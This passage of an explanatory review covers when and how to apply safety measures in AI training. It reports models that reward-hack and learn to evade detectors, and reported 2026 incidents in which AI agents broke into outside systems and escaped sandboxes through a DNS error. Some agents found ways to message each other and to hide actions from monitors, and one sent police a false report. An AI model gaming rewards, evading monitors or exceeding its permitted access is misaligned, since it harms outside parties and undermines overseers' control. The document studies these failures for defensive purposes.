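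The same calculation for the other detectors, with the error rates that the researchers measured before training, gives a less simple picture.

| Detector | Hacks caught | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
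| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The real detectors seldom flagged honest answers, but they missed many hacks. Even before the model had adapted, hacking earned as much reward as honest attempts under the judge and much more under the probe. Part of the gap between real and simulated detectors therefore comes from the kind of error the real ones made at the start, and the rest comes from the model's adaptation. In the first three runs with the judge, its accuracy fell by 43 percent during training.

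Accuracy before training also failed to predict which judge would hold up during training. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 started out about equally accurate, at 86 and 85 percent. But models trained under GLM 5.1, the more capable judge, solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained under Qwen3 235B.

### How often and how hard to penalise

In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct answer and changed the detector's threshold so that it flagged more or fewer answers. To compare the settings, they divided the average penalty in the first 20 training steps by the average of the model's other rewards. Hacking had not yet begun, so nearly all of these penalties were false alarms. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of answers with a 3-point penalty subtracts an average of 0.15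 points per answer. A model that solves 20 percent of the problems earns about 1.1 points per answer from its other rewards, so the ratio is 14 percent. Doubling either the penalty or the number of false alarms raises it to 27 percent.

Runs with a higher ratio hacked less (a correlation of −0.65). Small or infrequent penalties had no effect, and the model kept hacking despite them. But with probes, a higher ratio also correlated, more weakly (0.24), with learning to avoid the detector. The harshest setting combined a doubled penalty with one that rose in proportion to the probe's score, so almost every answer was penalized. In 40 percent of those runs, the model ended up giving only wrong answers.

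The hacking rate alone is a poor guide to whether a safeguard still works. In one run, the researchers set a probe to flag very many answers, and the model never took up hacking. But on a fixed set of known hacks, the probe's detection rate fell from 89 percent before the run to 48 percent after it, so a later hack would have been more likely to go undetected.

A supervisor can also drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. When the probe flagged the answers, dropping them stopped the model from learning to avoid the probe, although hacks the probe already missed could still spread. When the judge flagged them, dropping them brought no benefit. Even when answers were dropped using perfect labels, four runs in ten ended in hacking. Partial attempts at the hack stayed in the training data, and nothing discouraged them.

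### Easier problems

In the coding environment, easier problems reduced hacking without any detector. The untrained model solved 20, 38 and 49 percent of the problems in three sets of equal size. All ten training runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and the finished models scored about 4 points higher on the same test. Training on the easiest set for twice as long produced almost the same results, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

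On easier problems, a hack still earns the full 3.5 points, but its lead over honest answers is smaller. When the model solves 20 percent of problems, an honest answer earns 1.1 points on average, so a first successful hack scores 2.4 points higher. At 49 percent, the lead shrinks to about 1.5 points. Because the training algorithm compares answers to the same problem, the smaller lead probably weakens the update towards hacking. Correct answers are also common enough at that rate for the model to keep improving in the intended way.

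Wong and colleagues recommend a curriculum or easier problems on this basis, but each run used a fixed set of problems. The experiment supports an easier mix but does not show whether moving from easy to hard problems would work.

In the other two environments, the researchers then combined easier problems, a more sensitive detector, and either a stronger judge or the dropping of flagged answers. In the medical environment, hacking was 22 to 23 percentage points lower than in training without a detector, which matched the level in training without the loophole. In the biography environment, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. All of these results come from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers built and could label reliably.

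### Random errors and learnable errors

A detector with random errors can be treated as a noisy test whose faults average out. The supervisor needs a penalty large enough to make hacking unprofitable. With the coding rewards, a detector that catches a share $d$ of hacks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest answers needs a penalty

$$\lambda > \frac{3(1-p)}{d-f}$$

where $p$ is the share of problems that the model solves honestly. For the simulated 90 percent detector, this gives 3.0 at a solve rate of 20 percent, 2.4 at 35 percent and 1.9 at 49 percent. The best schedule under random error would start with a heavy penalty and reduce it as the model becomes more skilled, which also reduces the damage from false alarms. The supervisor could use the same detector throughout, since the model cannot wear it down.

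When the detector's errors follow a pattern, the model learns from the penalties which answers go undetected. The share of hacks caught then falls during training, and a penalty that was large enough at the start becomes too small. If the judge's share drops from 67 to 30 percent, the penalty needed at a solve rate of 35 percent rises from 3.1 to 7.4. Raising the penalty repeatedly puts more pressure on the model to avoid detection, which lowers the share again. It makes more sense to use the detector sparingly, drop flagged answers where that works, and repair or replace the detector once it starts to miss more. The Atari researchers relabelled data and retrained the Blocker after an agent found its blind spot.

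To tell which kind of error it faces, the supervisor has to check the detector during the run against labels that the model's training doesn't influence. A second detector is a poor substitute, because three judges that had played no part in training lost 30 to 34 percent of their accuracy on the same runs, nearly as much as the judge that had triggered the penalties. Careful human labels are more independent. If people label 100 hacks at the start and 100 later, a fall of about 13 percentage points in the share that the detector catches is distinguishable from chance.

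The supervisor has to search all the answers for those hacks, including the ones the detector passed, or it will never see what the detector misses. Wong and colleagues kept each penalty setting fixed for the whole run, so their study provides no experimental support for the falling penalty or the repaired detector.

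## What is known about timing in language-model training?

The models that Wong and colleagues penalised for reward hacking could already write code when the experiment began. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. During this stage, called *pretraining*, a supervisor can intervene by changing the text. A model in pretraining takes no actions, so any harm from a bad schedule comes later, when people use the model or when developers give it tools and train it further by trial and error.

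### Putting safety into the text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues developed a set of pretraining interventions in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They built a classifier to find unsafe web pages, then used those pages in three ways:

- *Rephrasing.* Another language model rewrites a harmful passage so that it keeps the useful facts but explains why the behaviour is dangerous.
- *Refusal examples.* The most harmful passages become short dialogues in which somebody asks for harmful help and the assistant declines, gives its reasons and sometimes offers a safer alternative.
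- *Metadata tags.* A special marker goes into harmful text at random, with a 5 percent chance at each position, so a passage of 1,000 tokens contains about 50 markers. The model learns to predict the markers along with the words.

Together these cut the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, from 38.8 to 8.4 percent on standard tests, without hurting general performance. The text was changed from the first token of training, so the result does not show whether a later start would have worked as well.

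The tags also allow a different decoding method, *SafeBeam*. In ordinary decoding, the model writes one token at a time, drawn at random from the ten most likely. *SafeBeam* instead extends ten partial answers at once and repeatedly discards the five in which the model gives the marker the highest probability of coming next. Because *SafeBeam* ranks the candidates and has no fixed cutoff, it drops five even when all ten are harmless and keeps five even when all ten are harmful.

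### Four starting points

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the one direct test of timing, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. The models saw only safe text until the interventions began, after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the tokens, and the interventions then continued to the end. A fourth model never received the interventions, so harmful text was filtered out for its whole run. The researchers tested all the interventions together, and also rephrasing and refusal examples without the tags.

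The researchers tested each model straight after pretraining, after *instruction tuning* (further training on example conversations, some of them about safety), and after one more pass over mathematics problems. The last test matters because fine-tuning on harmless data can erase safe behaviour, and many users fine-tune models for their own purposes. They also ran an automated search for character strings that, when added to a harmful request, make the model begin its reply with "Sure".

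The paper plots the attack success rates without printing the figures, so a reader can rank the starting points but not compare exact percentages.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20%, with 0% also good | 0% |
| Against the automated search | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

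The model that never received the interventions was the least safe after pretraining. Timing mattered most after the mathematics fine-tuning, where the models that started the interventions early were safest under both kinds of decoding. Sam and colleagues conclude that earlier is generally better. The fine-tuning results support this, but before the fine-tuning, under ordinary decoding, the models that started at 20 or 60 percent of pretraining were safer than the one that received the interventions from the beginning.

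To check for needless refusals, the researchers sent the models harmless requests and had another language model sort the replies. With ordinary decoding, models with an early start complied with slightly more of the requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but their answers were more helpful. The researchers think this is because a model that has learned the tags well discards the right candidates, which leaves better ones to choose from.

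The error bands in these plots come from sampling each model's answers five times. They don't include variation between pretraining runs, so a small gap between the 20 and 60 percent starts could be due to chance.

### Why the best start depends on the decoding

SafeBeam works only if the model has learned which text the tags go with, and a model trained with them from the first token has longer to learn this. Sam and colleagues checked this by training a probe of the model's internal activity on 500 safe and 500 unsafe passages, then measuring how well it separated safe from unsafe text in new passages. The probe did best on models that had seen tags from the start. Without tags, starting early helped only a little.

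Ordinary decoding does not use the markers to reject candidates. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model trained first on a large amount of safe general text may retain its later safety training better. A simpler reason may also be that tagged text is still harmful, so a model that gets it from the first token reads more of it and has more chance to learn to write it. SafeBeam could suppress this harmful output, but ordinary decoding would let it through. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

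Neither explanation accounts for the automated search, where the researchers were surprised to find that SafeBeam worked significantly better with a start at 20 or 60 percent than at 0 percent. A developer who mainly expects harmless fine-tuning would therefore choose an earlier start than one who expects this kind of attack, at least if both use SafeBeam.

### When, or how much?

A model that starts on the altered mixture earlier also gets more safety data. Models that start 0, 20 or 60 percent of the way through the run train on 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens of the mixture, so the earliest start provides 2.5 times as much safety data as the latest. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this difference.

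The confound between start time and the amount of safety data affects some results more than others. SafeBeam worked best with a start at 0 percent, but perhaps only because an earlier start provides more tagged text, so this result is weak evidence about timing. Under ordinary decoding, the models that got less safety data were often safer, so a benefit from more data cannot explain the ranking. The amount could still explain it if too much of the altered text does harm.

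An experiment could give every model the same amount of the altered mixture, 240 billion tokens, in the first, middle or last part of the run. This would also show whether a model forgets early safety training. The existing design cannot show that because every model that received the interventions kept receiving them until the end.

In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues trained models on *reflections*, short comments on the safety of the text just before them. They placed a reflection after each segment of up to about 100 words, without splitting sentences. This made 1.7-billion-parameter models better at recognising unsafe text and substantially reduced the success of attacks, including attacks by fine-tuning. The researchers also built an artificial medical world in which a model can work out unsafe behaviour from safe facts alone. Reflections prevented this better than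 filtering or rewriting the data. Inferences like this may explain why the model trained only on safe text did so badly in Sam and colleagues' experiment. *Beyond Safe Data* uses the same schedule throughout training, so it tests the kind of intervention but not when to begin.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison of early and late safety data. Some of its models read reflections from the first token. A separate late stage brings back all the harmful documents with reflections attached, and the model is trained only to predict the reflections. This stage contains as much reflection text as an early-start model reads over its whole run. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that took 14,585 training steps instead of the usual 5,000 or so for the end of the run. The late stage therefore matches the amount of reflection text but has nearly three times the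 usual number of steps and a learning rate that falls to zero. These differences are smaller than a 2.5-fold difference in the amount of data, though they could still affect the result.

Nobody has published a scheduling policy that uses measurements to decide when to add safety data in pretraining. The researchers in all of these studies set their schedules by hand. Each of Sam and colleagues' pretraining runs took six to seven days on 32 graphics processors, or about 5,000 processor-hours. A search with 30 such runs, matching the 30 agents in CISR's search on the frozen lake, would take about 150,000 processor-hours, or more than six months on the same machines if done one run at a time. Sam and colleagues' models are also very small by current standards.

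A supervisor could adapt within a single run using much less computing. Fine-tuning took at most about 16 processor-hours, so the supervisor could copy the model at ten points in the run, fine-tune each copy on harmless data and attack it, for about 3 percent more computing. This would directly test whether safe behaviour survives fine-tuning, but the supervisor would need full runs to find out whether a model that looks fragile at 20 percent of its training would still be fragile at the end.

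### Pausing a run

The most costly intervention is to stop training. OpenAI and Anthropic were the two largest developers to report doing so in 2026. Both stopped during reinforcement learning, when the models have tools and can act on other computers.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from working on any task in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining tasks one by one. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its training environments, test them with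 attacks and monitor more of its activity. Its largest planned run was still on hold, pending evidence from smaller runs that the model behaved well and the safeguards worked. Many tasks involving its upcoming model, Astra, also had to wait until engineers moved them to stricter environments, starting with safety research.

OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework.

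A supervisor that acts on beliefs would treat these reasons differently. The break-in makes it more likely that a model will do something harmful, while the capability evidence increases only the damage such a model could do. In the earlier example, the supervisor intervened when its belief in a harmful habit exceeded 0.278. If the possible harm doubles, that threshold falls to 0.139, so evidence that was too weak to justify a pause may now be enough, though the model's behaviour has not changed.

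Anthropic's pause followed similar events. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, because of a set-up error in an outside company's test environment. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In both cases the testers had deliberately removed the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to lapses in the company's operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

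According to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests, briefly stopped the internal ones, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also introduced a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when it detects aggressive probing or unauthorised internet access. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were to stay closed until staff had reviewed them or updated the classifier. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, point out that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

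OpenAI next paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 20 September, and resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October. By the time of the pause, the company had cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training and given them an "offline world" of saved web pages. One model got out through a configuration error in the DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and reached an outside chatbot (Business Standard, *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*).

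During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its most capable hacking agents try to break out of the training environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from isolated machines and ways to send each other messages through the hardware. A few internal services, such as those for logging and authentication, still had limited connections to the internet, and the agents found flaws in almost all of them. OpenAI fixed what they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's claim that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice.

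| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | Length | What had to happen before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | The break-in, and early evidence about Astra's abilities | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger, tested environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | The same | The run itself | Still on hold on 18 August | Good results from smaller runs |
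| Anthropic, announced in August | Unauthorised access during tests | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | For the last ones, manual review or a better classifier |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Frontier reinforcement learning and internal use | 11 days | Attacks by its own agents, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown |

### Incidents, thresholds and delay

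Each of these pauses followed an incident. Only OpenAI's August decision involved a measured threshold, and the company did not determine until 7 August, weeks after the break-in, that Astra might have critical abilities. None of the companies published a number that would trigger or end a pause. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI will keep its models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't explained what those safeguards would look like.

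A supervisor that waits for an incident before intervening allows at least one, and may allow many more because someone has to notice an incident first. If it notices one incident in ten, it will miss nine on average before it reacts. OpenAI and Anthropic both found earlier incidents when they looked back. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's review found that its agents had exploited websites, including some run by US government agencies, and that one agent had sent the Philadelphia police a false murder report.

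Near misses are a more useful signal because they are more common. Suppose that agents fail to escape ten times for every time they succeed, and that the supervisor sees every attempt. If it pauses training at the third failed attempt, it will stop before any escape about 75 percent of the time, since $(10/11)^3 \approx 0.75$. Pausing at the first failed attempt raises this to about 91 percent, but the supervisor will pause more often, sometimes for harmless mistakes.

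OpenAI's new monitoring uses classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A dangerous action could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flags it, which is much shorter than the time between an incident and a company-wide pause. Pausing when in doubt is reasonable if the pause is short and affects only one activity, because it then causes little disruption.

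The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covers. Over a year, that equals the computing used in about 73 days of the activity, nearly three times the 25 days of OpenAI's August and September pauses. The comparison is rough, because pausing a training run also delays a product and the idle processors can do other work, but it suggests that constant monitoring may take up more computing than occasional pauses.

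Monitoring can also fail when the agent finds a blind spot, as Wong and colleagues saw with their detectors. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. The Straits Times reports that they found a flaw agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

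### Arguing for safety before the run

On 28 September, while its training was still paused, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, even if no incident has occurred. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

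Under such a rule, training waits until somebody has made the case for continuing, instead of going on until somebody finds a reason to stop. A slow or noisy measurement then means more idle time rather than more time at risk. The supervisor still has to decide how much evidence is enough, but its mistakes now mostly affect the schedule and do less harm to other people's computers.

Safety cases were designed mainly for systems that stay the same after approval, but an agent in training changes with every block. A case based on tests of the agent's behaviour may be out of date within days, so the developer would need to renew it at intervals or when the agent's abilities jump. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are harder to make for AI models than for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

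Testing alone would also take too long. If a run contains a million episodes with tools, keeping the expected number of escapes below one requires a rate under one in a million. By the $3/n$ rule of thumb used earlier, showing that takes about three million episodes without an escape. A developer can argue more easily from the environment. If the training cluster has no internet connection, the agent can't reach other people's systems however badly it behaves, unless the barrier has a hole. Searching for holes is easier than predicting how a changing agent will behave, but the DNS error survived OpenAI's August repairs, so the search has to continue during training.

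OpenAI has since put part of the proposal into practice. In a 23 October statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it said that large-scale attacks by its own agents are now part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed. It has set aside computing power to run those attacks continuously.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, internal use, and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because that is when it is least sure the model will behave. As the model gains access to more of the world, the company relies more on the model's own alignment and on limits built into each product. OpenAI also said it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more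 time to meet its safety standards, and that the new requirements slow its releases.

This sequence resembles CISR's, but people wrote it and people judge the reviews, whereas CISR's supervisor learned its order and its pass marks.

In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all internal tests of its agents until it is confident that it can control and track them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The company traced some of the misbehaviour to training environments that may have led models to expect a reward for finding loopholes. If that is right, isolation contains the damage but doesn't remove the cause, so the company also has to fix those environments.

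### No learned schedule in use

No developer is known to use a learned schedule to decide when to pause training, tighten its isolation or let a model move to the next stage. The learned schedules that researchers have tested on language models choose practice problems, as in the bandits described earlier. People made the decisions to pause, reacting to particular events and relying on handwritten rules.

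The handful of pauses also gives a bandit almost no data, since each was prompted by a different failure and involved different models, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had kept training. The alerts are a better place to begin. Each serious one ends within about half an hour, either with staff dismissing it or with a pause, so a developer that raises many of them would soon have a record it could use to set its alarm threshold. As with Wong and colleagues' detectors, the developer would also have to check some of the activity that raised no alarm.
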